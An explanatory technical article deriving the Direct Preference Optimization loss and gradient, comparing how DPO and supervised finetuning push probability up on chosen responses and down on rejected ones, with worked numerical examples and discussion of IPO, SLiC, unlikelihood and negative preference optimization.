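# The gradient of Direct Preference Optimization and how its push against rejected responses differs from supervised finetuning

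## What do supervised finetuning and DPO each train a model to do?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) finetunes a language model on comparisons, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the preferred response and the other one, relative to the gap at the start of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to fit a model to human preferences. DPO usually follows supervised finetuning (SFT), a simpler procedure that raises the probability of good responses provided by developers.

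Developers still use DPO, mostly in open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 releases that relied on DPO or a closely related method. However, he thinks labs with enough engineers can get higher peak performance from other methods.

### How a language model scores a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, the model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to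 one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Such products become tiny very quickly. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and it may still be a perfectly ordinary answer. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Writing π for the model and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response y:

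log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This quantity is the log-probability of the response. It is never positive, and it moves towards zero as the response becomes more likely.

A program can use these probabilities to generate text or to score text that already exists. To generate text, it samples a token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. To score a response, it feeds in the prompt and the complete response together and records the probability that the model gave to each token of the response. A mask inside the network keeps each position from using later tokens. This second procedure is called teacher forcing, because the context at every step is the given text rather than tokens sampled from the model. Suppose that the given response opens with "The", but the model gives "Sure" a much higher probability. Sampling might not produce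 the response in a million attempts. Under teacher forcing, the model still gets "The" as context for the second token, and the mismatch only adds one low number to the sum. Developers can therefore score, and train on, text that the model would almost never generate.

### The SFT loss

SFT applies teacher forcing to a set of target responses and adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. For a prompt x and a target y+,

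SFT loss = −log π(y+ | x)

which is the sum of −log π over the tokens of y+. A target token to which the model already gives probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 contributes 4.6. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every target token a probability of one. Gradient descent lowers it by many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

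The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) explains that the supervised finetuning loss covers only the response, not the prompt. If the prompt is a request for the square of 2 and the response is "The result is 4.", the model processes both, but only the response's tokens count toward the loss. Responses may come from hired annotators, question-and-answer websites or another language model that has already been finetuned.

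SFT therefore trains a model to imitate. Its loss includes only one response per prompt, so responses outside the training set can lose probability only as a by-product of the update that raises the target. If a developer knows that one answer is good and another is bad, the only way to use the second fact in SFT is to leave the bad answer out of the training data.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

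Comparisons supply that missing information. They are also often easier to collect because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, people can usually say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer. Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y+ and a rejected response y−.

To learn from such triples, one needs an assumption about how a judge's choices relate to quality. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the two rewards as follows:

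P(y+ beats y−) = exp(r(x, y+)) / ( exp(r(x, y+)) + exp(r(x, y−)) ) = σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks either response half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the gap, and the derivation of DPO relies on this property.

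RLHF uses the assumption in two stages after SFT. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, by minimising −log σ( r(x, y+) − r(x, y−) ) over the dataset, so that its scores fit the judges' choices. They then use reinforcement learning, typically PPO, to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This second stage requires sampling from the language model throughout training and has a reputation for instability.

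### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the goal of that reinforcement-learning stage and shows how to reach it without a reward model. The goal is to find the model π that maximises

(average reward of π's responses) − β · KL( π ‖ πref )

The second model, πref, is the reference model: a frozen copy of the language model, usually as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from πref, as the average of log( π(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) over responses sampled from π. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

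**Step 1: merge the two terms.** Both are averages over the same responses. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the problem into minimising the average, over π's responses, of

log π(y | x) − log( πref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) )

**Step 2: find the optimum.** The expression inside the second logarithm looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all possible responses Z(x) and divide by it:

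πopt(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL( π ‖ πopt ) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so π affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model for this objective is πopt.

The formula makes each response's optimal probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that only three responses exist, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With β = 0.5, the penalty for moving away from the reference is half as large, and they become about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

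This formula is of little direct use for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

**Step 3: solve for the reward.** The central move in the paper is to read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( πopt(y | x) / πref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the toy case with β = 1, the three log ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and log Z is 0.77. Adding log Z to each log ratio gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Even without log Z, the log ratios differ from each other by the same amounts as the rewards.

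The fourth step cancels the normaliser. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses share a prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining terms use only probabilities that a program can compute by teacher forcing.

**Step 5: fit the model to the data.** Replace πopt with the model in training, π, and choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. For one pair, this gives

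DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y+ | x) / πref(y+ | x) ) − β log( π(y− | x) / πref(y− | x) ) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of a response: β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward of y+ minus that of y− is the margin, so the loss is simply −log σ(margin). When training begins, π and πref are the same model, the margin is zero for every pair, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A margin of 2 brings it down to 0.13, while a margin of −2 raises it to 2.13.

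The derivation shows that the model that fits the preferences best also maximizes the RLHF objective, provided that judges choose as Bradley–Terry assumes, the dataset is rich enough to determine the rewards, and the network can represent the optimum. It doesn't describe the path gradient descent takes, or where the model ends up after one pass over a finite set of pairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the related point that DPO has no theoretical guarantee about how much a given fall in the loss raises the expected reward.

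### What beta and the reference model do

In the original objective, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the final loss, it multiplies the log ratios but still controls how far the model drifts. To reach a margin of 2 with β = 0.5, the log-probability of y+ has to rise by 4 relative to that of y−. With β = 0.1, it has to rise by 20. The loss therefore flattens out sooner with a larger β, which keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task, and they tried values from 0.05 to 5 in a controlled experiment on film reviews.

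DPO measures how far each response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model, so the chosen response only has to gain on the rejected one, not become more probable than it. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −300 to a long chosen response and −100 to a short rejected one. If training moves them to −290 and −130, the chosen response has gained 40 on the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 4 and the loss is a negligible 0.02, even though the rejected response is still vastly more likely.

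Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once and store them in a file, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory use by about half. Training needs only these stored values from the reference model, which shows how weak the KL constraint has become. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) accurately describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, since no term in the loss measures the KL divergence itself. For each prompt, the loss compares the trained model with the reference on only two responses, y+ and y−, so the probabilities of all other responses can change without affecting the loss.

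### Where the pairs come from

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the model being trained a policy. Training is on-policy if the responses are sampled from that model, and off-policy if they come from a fixed outside source, such as a person, another model or a file of old samples. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses "on-policy" slightly more loosely, to include samples from a recent checkpoint of the model.

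In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues proposed sampling two responses per prompt from the reference model, collecting preferences between them, and training on the resulting pairs. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so the pairs are at first typical of what it writes. They can become less typical as training changes the model, because the dataset stays fixed.

The DPO paper's own experiments departed from the recipe. Only the film-review task used pairs from the model that was then trained. That model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, which gave six pairs per opening. The summarisation task used human judgments on samples from a different, similarly trained model. The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations in which an unknown large language model had written both responses. It had no SFT model, so the paper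 made a reference model by finetuning on the chosen responses alone. The paper recommends this step to reduce the mismatch between model and data.

Since then, it has become normal to use pairs that the model being trained did not write. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the dataset for the open model Tülu 3 took its responses from a large pool of models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the data for Olmo 3's DPO stage: 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, another 125,000 pairs ranked by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses in the GPT-ranked pairs because a strong contrast within each pair was critical to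 any improvement. The model being trained may hardly ever produce rejected responses like these.

The DPO loss is the same in all these cases. Training scores two stored texts by teacher forcing, computes the margin and updates the parameters, without sampling any new text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a variant called online DPO that does sample. At every step, the current model generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. Online DPO therefore brings back the reward model and the computation for generating responses, which DPO had removed.

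Nor does the standard loss correct for the origin of its data. In reinforcement learning, the usual correction weights each sample by a ratio: its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a proper correction for preference data needs such a ratio too. Plain DPO has nothing of the sort. (The reference model's probability does appear in the loss, but as a baseline for the implicit reward. It stays there even when the reference model wrote none of the responses.)

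It is reasonable to leave out where the responses came from. Bradley–Terry describes how a judge chooses between two given responses, and if it holds, it holds no matter who wrote them. With unlimited data covering every kind of response, the best fit would be the same whatever the source. But real datasets cover only a small fraction of the possible responses, and what happens to the probability of the rest depends on the network and the optimiser.

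### The puzzle

SFT and DPO both take fixed text, score it by teacher forcing and improve the score by gradient descent. Both often use text that the model did not write, so the origin of the data alone cannot explain a difference between them. Like the SFT gradient, the DPO gradient includes a push towards the chosen response.

Yet *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) reports that the chosen response's probability rarely drops during SFT, whereas during off-policy DPO the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both gradually decline. This is compatible with the DPO loss because, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes, the margin can also grow when both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls further. But the derivation doesn't explain why DPO so often leaves the chosen response less likely than before, even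 though it pushes that response up at every step.

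## How does the DPO gradient break down into SFT gradients?

SFT minimises −log π(y | x) for one response. The DPO loss contains such a term for each of its two responses, so its gradient is a combination of two SFT gradients. Differentiating the loss gives this combination and shows that β and the reference model, which have no counterpart in SFT, affect only the size of the update from a pair, not the directions of the two SFT gradients.

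### From the loss to its gradient

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity changes with each of the model's parameters. Training subtracts a small multiple of the loss's gradient from the parameters. For one preference pair with margin m,

DPO loss = −log σ(m)

m = β ( log π(y+ | x) − log π(y− | x) ) − β ( log πref(y+ | x) − log πref(y− | x) )

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is its slope with respect to m, times the gradient of m.

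For the slope, the derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and 1 − σ(m) equals σ(−m). Therefore

d(−log σ(m)) / dm = −σ(m) σ(−m) / σ(m) = −σ(−m)

For the gradient of m, the second bracket contains only the reference model, whose parameters never change. It contributes nothing, which leaves

∇m = β ( ∇log π(y+ | x) − ∇log π(y− | x) )

Multiplying the two results gives

∇(DPO loss) = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y+ | x) − ∇log π(y− | x) )

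Since the SFT loss on a response y is −log π(y | x), the same equation reads

∇(DPO loss) = β · w · ( ∇(SFT loss on y+) − ∇(SFT loss on y−) ), with w = σ(−m)

A DPO step on one pair is thus an SFT step towards the chosen response minus an SFT step towards the rejected one. The DPO weight w is the sigmoid of the difference in implicit reward between the two responses (y− minus y+). Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the implicit rewards were the true rewards, w would be the probability that a judge prefers y− to y+. At the start of training, w is 0.5 for every pair.

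Rafailov and colleagues give the correct formula in the main text of their paper, but they swap the two responses inside the sigmoid when they derive it in the appendix. The derivation therefore ends with a weight of σ(m), which would be largest on the pairs that the model already separates well. A numerical check supports the main text's weight, σ(−m). Raising m from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.403 to 0.371, a slope of −0.32, and the size of that slope matches σ(−0.75), which is 0.32, rather than σ(0.75), which is 0.68.

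### The same gradient from two weighted log-likelihoods

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, put the result in a form that makes the comparison with SFT easier. They replace the DPO loss with

−ω log π(y+ | x) + ω log π(y− | x), with ω = β · w

and treat ω as a fixed number during differentiation, even though it depends on the model. Without that rule, the product rule would add a further term for the change in ω, and the gradient would no longer match. After each update, the program computes ω afresh.

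The two losses have the same gradient but different values. For a new pair with log-probabilities of −300 for y+ and −100 for y−, and with β = 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.69. Here ω is 0.05, so the substitute loss is 15 − 5 = 10. The substitute is useful because researchers can study its positive and negative halves separately, as Wang and colleagues did at checkpoints throughout training.

If we delete the second term and set ω to 1, the substitute loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss on y+. Unlike SFT on the chosen responses, DPO therefore also pushes against the rejected responses, and it scales its updates by ω, which varies from pair to pair and over time.

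### One weight for both responses and every token

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its gradient. Every token of y+ gets an SFT push with the factor β · w, and every token of y− gets a reversed SFT push with the same factor. DPO cannot mark which tokens made the rejected response worse. If the rejected response's only flaw is one wrong digit in a long calculation, the wrong digit gets the same factor as every token in the correct steps around it.

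If the two responses open with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly, because the token, the context and the factor are identical. After the first difference, the contexts differ, so the pushes generally don't cancel even on identical words.

In their appendix, Ren and Sutherland write the DPO loss as the log-sigmoid of a difference between two whole-response SFT losses, up to a constant from the reference model. Because there is only one difference, all tokens share a single weight. Their main text describes the sigmoid as a value for each token, which could suggest that tokens have separate weights.

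The two pushes can differ in size even though they share a factor. That factor multiplies each response's SFT gradient, and one gradient can be larger than the other, for instance because its response is longer or contains less probable tokens.

Because of the shared weight, the push towards the chosen response y+ can also weaken when the rejected response y− becomes less likely, even if the model has not learned y+. In SFT, the push towards a target weakens only as the model learns that target.

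### A worked example

The table shows five possible states of a pair during training with β = 0.1. Changes in log-probability are measured in nats relative to the reference model. A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72.

| Change in log π(y+) | Change in log π(y−) | Gap in nats | Margin | Loss | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −5 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
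| −8 | −15 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0 | −46 | 46 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −5 | +2 | −7 | −0.7 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

In the second row, the chosen response has become about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model. In the third row, it has become about 3,000 times less likely. The margin, loss and weight are the same in both rows because they depend only on the gap, so the weight does not rise in the third row to make up for the lost probability. A developer who watches only the loss curve cannot tell these outcomes apart and has to log the two log-probabilities separately.

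The fourth row shows the most extreme coupling between the halves. The chosen response has gained no probability, yet the factor on the push towards y+ has shrunk to a fiftieth of its initial value, so the pair has little effect left on training.

The weight falls slowly at this value of β. To halve it from 0.5 to 0.25, the margin has to reach log 3, or about 1.1, which takes a gap of about 11 nats. By then the odds of y+ against y− have risen by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Long responses can reach this gap through small changes to each token. If both responses have 200 tokens, the gap reaches 11 nats when each token of y+ becomes about 3% more likely and each token of y− about 3% less likely.

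### How β changes the size of the update

β enters the gradient twice, as a factor in front and inside the sigmoid, and the two effects can oppose each other. Ren and Sutherland describe the result as two-sided. When the model ranks a pair worse than the reference model does, a larger β strengthens the update and speeds up the correction. When the margin is positive, a larger β shrinks the weight, which holds the model closer to the reference.

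That second statement is true of the weight w, but not always of the whole factor β · w. Differentiating the factor with the gap fixed shows that it grows with β until the margin reaches about 1.28, then shrinks. The table compares the two values of β that Rafailov and colleagues used for their main experiments.

| Gap in nats | β · w with β = 0.1 | β · w with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.497 |
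| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| 22 | 0.010 | 0.000008 |

With β = 0.5, a pair's factor starts five times larger than with β = 0.1, but the pair contributes almost nothing once the gap reaches 11 nats. With β = 0.1, the pair keeps contributing for much longer. Both halves of the gradient, including the negative one, can therefore accumulate more when β is small.

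Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. That division largely cancels any factor common to all pairs, such as the β in front, but not differences between pairs in the same batch. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88 and still counts for more than twice as much as a pair with a margin of 0.7. In practice, the weight matters mostly because it sets how much each pair contributes relative to the others, and a fall in all the weights together slows training less than the formula suggests.

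### What happens without the weight

The reference model appears in the gradient only inside the weight. Removing the weight therefore removes the reference model too, and leaves a much cruder loss:

−log π(y+ | x) + α log π(y− | x)

Here α is a constant between 0 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues tested this loss as a baseline under the name "unlikelihood", and tried four values of α from 0.05 to 1 in their film-review experiment. They left it out of the comparisons on summarisation and dialogue because models trained with it generally produced meaningless responses on those tasks. The two summarisation samples they print both begin with a few words related to the forum post and then consist almost entirely of the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

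Such training can diverge because its loss has no lower bound. The SFT term cannot fall below zero, but log π(y− | x) can fall without limit. After log π(y− | x) has fallen by 100 nats, the baseline still pushes y− down with the same factor α as at the start of training. DPO with β = 0.1 would by then have a weight of about 0.00005, assuming that the log-probability of y+ had not changed. DPO's loss also cannot fall below zero.

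Two samples are weak evidence of how often the collapse happens. The baseline also differs from DPO in having no reference model, no β and no weight that falls as the gap widens, so its failure does not show which of these differences matters most. Work on machine unlearning, which trains models to stop producing particular texts, gives some independent support for the falling weight. Wang and colleagues explain that simply minimising the log-probability of unwanted text can destabilise training and make the model collapse. Negative preference optimization counters this with a weight of 2σ( β log( π(y− | x) / πref(y− | x) ) ). This weight starts at 1 and approaches zero as the unwanted response becomes less likely. Unlike the DPO weight, it does not depend on a chosen response.

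The baseline took its name from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, but their loss is different. They wanted to cure language models of repetition. In continuations that their standard model wrote by always picking the likeliest token, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their remedy adds a penalty for each unwanted token c, such as a word that has already occurred in the context:

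−log( 1 − π(c | context) )

If p is the probability of c, the slope of this penalty with respect to log p is p/(1 − p). The slope is 9 for a token with probability 0.9, 1 for 0.5, and about 0.01 for 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes hard on unwanted tokens that the model is likely to produce and hardly at all on those it already rarely produces. The penalty is also never negative. The 2023 baseline instead minimises log p, whose slope is 1 at every probability. That baseline ended up repeating one word, but this is little evidence about the original method it is named after, which made text less repetitive.

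### IPO and SLiC change the scalar

Other functions of the margin can take the place of the log-sigmoid. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as one member of a family of losses f(m), where f is a convex function that slopes downward at m = 0. The family includes IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which uses a squared error, and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration), which uses a hinge. The chain rule works as before and gives

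∇f(m) = β · f′(m) · ( ∇log π(y+ | x) − ∇log π(y− | x) )

The bracket does not depend on f. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that setting f(m) = −log σ(m) gives the usual DPO factor. The table lists −β · f′(m), the number that multiplies the bracket in an update, with examples for β = 0.1.

| Method | f(m) | Factor on both halves | Gap of 7 nats | Gap of 20 nats |
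|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | β σ(−m) | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 2β(1 − m) | 0.06 | −0.2 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | β if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The DPO factor never reaches zero. If the data always favour the same response of a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and Tang and colleagues point out that the best fit is at an infinite margin. SLiC's factor drops to zero once the margin reaches 1. IPO's factor is zero at a margin of 1 and changes sign beyond it, so a pair past that point gets an update that lowers the probability of y+ and raises that of y−.

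These formulas somewhat simplify the original methods. In the notation of *Cal-DPO* (2024), IPO's target gap is 1/(2β) nats rather than 1/β, so the same β sets a different target in each version. The original SLiC compares log-likelihoods without a reference model and, according to *AMaPO* (2025), adds an SFT objective to prevent degeneration. That objective adds a separate SFT gradient outside the bracket, which neither DPO nor IPO has.

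Changing the scalar seems to matter less than one might expect. In 2024 experiments, Tang and colleagues found that losses from this family reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, provided they tuned β for each loss. None of these scalars distinguishes the second and third rows of the worked example, since each depends only on the gap. In the third row, IPO would still multiply both halves by 0.06, however far the probabilities of the two responses had fallen together.

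### Is SFT a special case of implicit-reward learning?

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose a common origin for SFT and DPO. They argue that SFT learns the same kind of implicit reward as DPO.

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of the implicit reward of the preferred response y+ is β ∇log π(y+ | x), which points in the same direction as an SFT step on y+. SFT therefore raises the implicit reward of its targets, while DPO raises the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

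Wang and colleagues aim for something stronger: to derive the SFT loss from a principle of imitation. Their argument has four steps.

1. They start from the goal of making the model's behaviour match an expert's. The objective is a measure of the difference between the two distributions, plus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.
2. A standard duality turns this into a search over reward functions. For each candidate reward, an inner problem asks for the model that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty.
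3. That inner problem is the RLHF objective from which DPO starts, so its solution links the reward to log( π / πref ) in the same way, up to terms for the value of the starting and final states.
4. They choose total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, as the measure of difference. Substituting the solution then leaves the average of log π(y | x) over the expert's responses, plus terms that they treat as constant. Maximising it is SFT.

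The argument depends on several assumptions. Wang and colleagues use the KL penalty in step 1 in place of imitation learning's traditional entropy bonus. Total variation is essential, since other measures lead to other losses. They also assume that the initial model is already optimal for some initial reward, which is harmless because a model that equals the reference is optimal when all rewards are equal.

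The derivation's weak point is a restriction on the size of the reward. The duality in step 2 uses the convex conjugate, which for total variation is the identity function only for inputs between −1/2 and 1/2. The proof initially confines rewards to this range but then drops the condition. Implicit rewards are unbounded, and with β = 0.1, any log ratio beyond 5 nats puts them outside the range. The derivation is better read as a useful analogy between SFT and DPO, valid near the reference model, than as a proof that SFT is reward learning throughout training.

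The reference model enters the two gradients differently. In the derived SFT objective, log πref(y | x) is an added constant, so differentiation removes it. In DPO, it is inside the sigmoid and remains in the gradient as part of the weight. As the model moves away from its starting point, the SFT gradient therefore weakens only as the targets become well learned.

Wang and colleagues suggest a smaller SFT learning rate to compensate. They cut it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and to 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, the length-adjusted win rate after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral. The gain is useful in practice, but it cannot confirm the theory, because any account in which SFT moves the model too far would also predict it.

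Wang and colleagues also tried minimising a weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses, which gave poor results at every setting they tested. They then split both datasets into four parts and alternated between the methods. Each return to SFT lowered the unadjusted win rate, first from 7.0% to 5.1%, later from 11.3% to 8.9%, and then from 12.9% to 8.4%. They conclude that the objectives conflict in this setting. The experiment can't distinguish this from a conflict between the datasets, because the SFT and DPO stages trained on different responses.

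## SFT also lowers other responses, so what does the explicit negative gradient add?

SFT on a chosen response also lowers the probability of other responses, because probabilities must sum to one. This side effect is the implicit negative gradient. DPO adds an explicit negative gradient, a term that directly lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. The difference is easiest to see in single-token prediction, where both effects have exact formulas.

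### The residual of an SFT step

Write z(k) for the logit of token k, p(k) for its probability and t for the target token. By the definition of softmax, the SFT loss for this token is

−log p(t) = −z(t) + log( exp z(1) + exp z(2) + … )

The first term depends only on the target's logit, and its derivative is −1. The derivative of the second term with respect to z(k) is exp z(k) divided by the sum, which is p(k). The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is therefore

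p(k) − 1 for the target, and p(k) for every other token

This list of numbers is the residual. Ren and Sutherland write it as the predicted distribution minus a one-hot target, which is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token.

Gradient descent moves the logits against the residual, so the target's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p(t) and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's probability. Among the other tokens, the most probable one's logit falls most, while the logit of a token with near-zero probability hardly changes. These decreases come entirely from the second term of the loss, the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

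Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A is the most probable, and SFT trains on C with a step size of 1. The first step lowers the logits of A, B and D by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.02, and raises the logit of C by 0.92. The table shows the probabilities after one, two and three steps.

| Token | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.277 | 0.171 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.224 | 0.168 | 0.116 |
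| C (target) | 0.08 | 0.274 | 0.531 | 0.693 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The step size here applies to the logits, whereas real training changes parameters. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, where only the last layer learns, the logit step size is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector that the rest of the network computes for the input. A step size of 1 is very large for finetuning, but it makes the changes visible.

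### Why some other tokens rise

B and D gain probability in the first step, although neither is the target and both their logits fall. This happens because softmax depends only on differences between logits, and the logit of A, which had most of the probability, falls much further than theirs.

For a small step, the relative change in a token's probability is the change in its logit minus the average change over all logits, weighted by probability. Inserting the residual gives a simple rule. A non-target token k gains probability if

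p(k) + p(t) < S, where S is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities

At the start of the example, S is 0.54. The left-hand side is 0.28 for B and 0.10 for D, so both rise, and 0.78 for A, so A falls. S cannot exceed the largest single probability. The most probable token therefore always falls if it is not the target, and once the target is the most probable token, every other token falls. In the table, C passes A in the second step, and B and D both lose probability.

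SFT therefore tends to push everything else down late in training, but it doesn't always do so. It raises the most other tokens when the model is confident in one token and the developer trains on a very unlikely one. If token A had a probability of 0.95 and the target 0.001, S would be at least 0.90, and a small step would raise the probability of every token except A.

In a real network, SFT can also make other responses more likely, because they share parameters with the target. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) tracked both responses of each pair while finetuning only on the preferred one. The rejected response became more likely too, for both Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains why such gains can be temporary. At first, the update on the target also raises the probability of similar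 responses. This effect fades as the model becomes confident in the target, and the downward pressure from normalisation then dominates. A developer therefore cannot rely on SFT to make a particular bad response less likely.

### Reversing the sign

An explicit negative step on C uses the same residual with the opposite sign. The logit of C falls by 0.92, and those of A, B and D rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.02, so tokens that were already likely gain most. For a single step, the sign is the only difference from SFT, but over many steps the opposite sign changes how training behaves, because the size of the push depends on the token's probability.

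The table below gives the size of the push on the trained token's logit. The last column covers the unlikelihood penalty of Welleck and colleagues, whose push shrinks as the unwanted token becomes unlikely. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) derives the gradients of both this penalty and DPO.

| Probability of the token | SFT, upward | Explicit negative, downward | Unlikelihood, downward |
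|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The SFT and explicit negative columns are identical, but SFT raises the token's probability towards one, where the push on it vanishes. In the four-token example, the probability of C reaches about 0.92 after ten steps, and the upward push on it shrinks from 0.92 to 0.08. The explicit negative step lowers the token's probability towards zero, where the push is strongest. The logit of C falls by 0.92 in the first step and by slightly more in each later one, so it has fallen by more than 92 after 100 steps.

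SFT can settle because it has a target distribution. Suppose that 60% of the training examples with a given context continue with C and 40% with B. The average residual is the predicted distribution minus these frequencies, so it is zero when the model predicts exactly 60% and 40%. The average loss is also at its minimum there, 0.67. If every example has the same continuation, the minimum is zero, which the loss approaches ever more slowly but never reaches.

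Unlike the SFT loss, the explicit negative term has no stable point where training can settle. Wang and colleagues point out that its loss has no lower bound and specifies no target. If several rejected tokens follow the same context, the average gradient is still zero when the model's predictions match their frequencies. But that point is a maximum of the loss, so after any small departure from it, training moves the model further away.

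In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compare the constant push of plain gradient ascent, which minimises log π(y | x) on unwanted text, with negative preference optimization (NPO), which differs only in its falling weight. For a simple two-class model with nearly unrelated examples, they prove that the parameters' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

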